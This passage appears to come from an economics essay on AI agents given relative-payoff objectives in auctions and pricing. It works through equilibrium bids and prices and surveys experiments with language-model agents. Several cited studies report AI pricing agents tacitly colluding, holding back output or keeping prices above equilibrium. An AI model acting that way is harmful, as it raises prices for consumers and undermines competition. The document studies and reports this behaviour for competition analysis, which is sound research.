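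All these effects should shrink in large markets if each agent tries to beat the average rival. In a first-price auction for one item with N bidders and evenly spread values, a tournament bidder bids N/(N + 1) of her value, while a selfish bidder bids (N − 1)/N. The difference is a sixth of her value with two bidders and less than a hundredth with ten. The effects don't shrink in this way if the goal is to beat a particular competitor, as with Google's setting, or if the agent in second place cares only about catching the leader. A large platform may also consist of many small markets. Thousands of advertisers may use a search engine while only three compete for a particular search term.

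### Price collusion

The prediction about agents that set prices should interest competition authorities most. Researchers have worried for several years that pricing software may learn to keep prices high without an agreement between its owners. In 2020, Calvano and co-authors found that programs did this when they used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation.

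Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two Q-learning agents learned to cooperate. If each agent's score had been its own payoff minus the other's, defecting against a cooperator would have scored 3, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both have scored 0, so the agents would have gained nothing by cooperating.

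The same reasoning applies to prices. In the earlier example of two firms with similar products, selfish firms that don't collude charge 4 and earn 32 each, while colluding firms charge 6 and earn 36 each. If one colluding firm cuts its price to 4.5, it earns 40.5 for a while. The other can punish it by going back to a price of 4 for good. The first firm then earns 32 instead of 36 in every later round, so a patient selfish firm won't risk cutting its price.

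A firm with a relative-payoff objective would cut its price to 3, because it would still earn 36 while its rival's profit fell to 18. The low prices that follow as punishment don't deter it, since they hurt both firms equally and leave it no worse off relative to its rival.

Milder spite makes collusion harder but still possible. With the threat of permanent punishment, two selfish firms can sustain a price of 6 if each values the next round's payoff at 53% or more of the current one's. The threshold rises to 75% when α = 0.5, and when α = 1 the firms can't sustain that price however patient they are.

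In recent experiments, AI agents sometimes avoided competing hard, a tendency that a relative objective could undo. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 was told to maximize a firm's profit by choosing its output over 300 periods. It produced the equilibrium quantity against conventional programs, but two copies of GPT-4 held back output and usually earned more than the equilibrium profit. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that programs using neural networks learn collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language-model agents may pass up a profitable price cut because they expect it to lower the rival's future prices.

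AI agents can charge high prices even when no threat of punishment deters them from undercutting each other. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tested two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 is the selfish equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price, their prices averaged 1.86, so far above the monopoly price that they earned 11% less than in equilibrium. When one agent cut its price, the other barely reacted, and only 1% of the model's responses mentioned a price war or retaliation. An agent that switched to its most profitable price would have gained almost four times the equilibrium profit over seven periods. An agent rewarded for beating its rival would have a further reason to look for that price cut.

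When the researchers told the agents to punish price cuts, prices settled at the monopoly level, profits were 51% above equilibrium, and undercutting was no longer profitable. A relative-payoff objective should break this arrangement too, for the reason given above, but the experiment did not test this.

With three or more firms, two could still help each other at the expense of a third, so relative objectives work better against market-wide collusion than against smaller alliances. Collusion may also be fragile even without relative objectives. Grondin and colleagues find that agents with different learning settings have difficulty all reaching high profits, and competing firms would probably have different settings if they chose them independently.

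### Whether trained agents reach equilibrium

Most of these predictions assume that agents play an equilibrium. GPT-5-mini's accuracy in first-price auctions is encouraging, because the right bid there depends on what the other bidders do. But the selfish equilibrium of that auction is a standard textbook result, so a model may be recalling it. The spiteful equilibrium is much less familiar, and a model told to beat its rivals might bid high instead of working it out.

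The Qwen3-8B agents were far from any equilibrium. Multiplying all prices by ten, which should not affect a firm's decision, lowered their average from 1.86 to 0.98 on the same scale. An agent this sensitive to the size of the numbers could respond to a relative objective in ways no formula predicts. Larger and more recent models may well do better, but that needs testing in the market concerned.

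Some predictions depend less on equilibrium than others. A losing bidder in a second-price auction can raise the winner's price whatever the other agents believe, and a punishment that hurts two firms equally can't change the difference between their profits. Estimates of revenue and of how often the wrong bidder wins depend on every agent's exact bid, so they are much less reliable.

The human experiments are also an uncertain guide to how AI agents will bid. They suggest an average spite weight of around 0.1 or less in second-price auctions, but we can't use that figure to predict the behavior of an agent whose owner has set its weight to 1. People's mistakes don't carry over reliably either, since people tend to overbid in second-price auctions and most of the language models underbid.

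The human data may be more useful for comparing auction rules. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, like people, made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions. Where there were enough bids to compare, the models also bid more accurately when the price rose step by step. But GPT-5-mini made almost no errors in the private-value auctions it completed, so this similarity to people may weaken as models improve.

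A direct test would be cheap, since Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for less than $400. If three bidders in their second-price auction each tried to maximize their own profit minus the average rival's, they should bid about 6 points above value on average in the spiteful equilibrium. In the first-price auction, they should bid about 2 points more than selfish bidders. GPT-5-mini's average error in the second-price auction was about 0.05 points, so even a weak response to the new goal would be easy to see.
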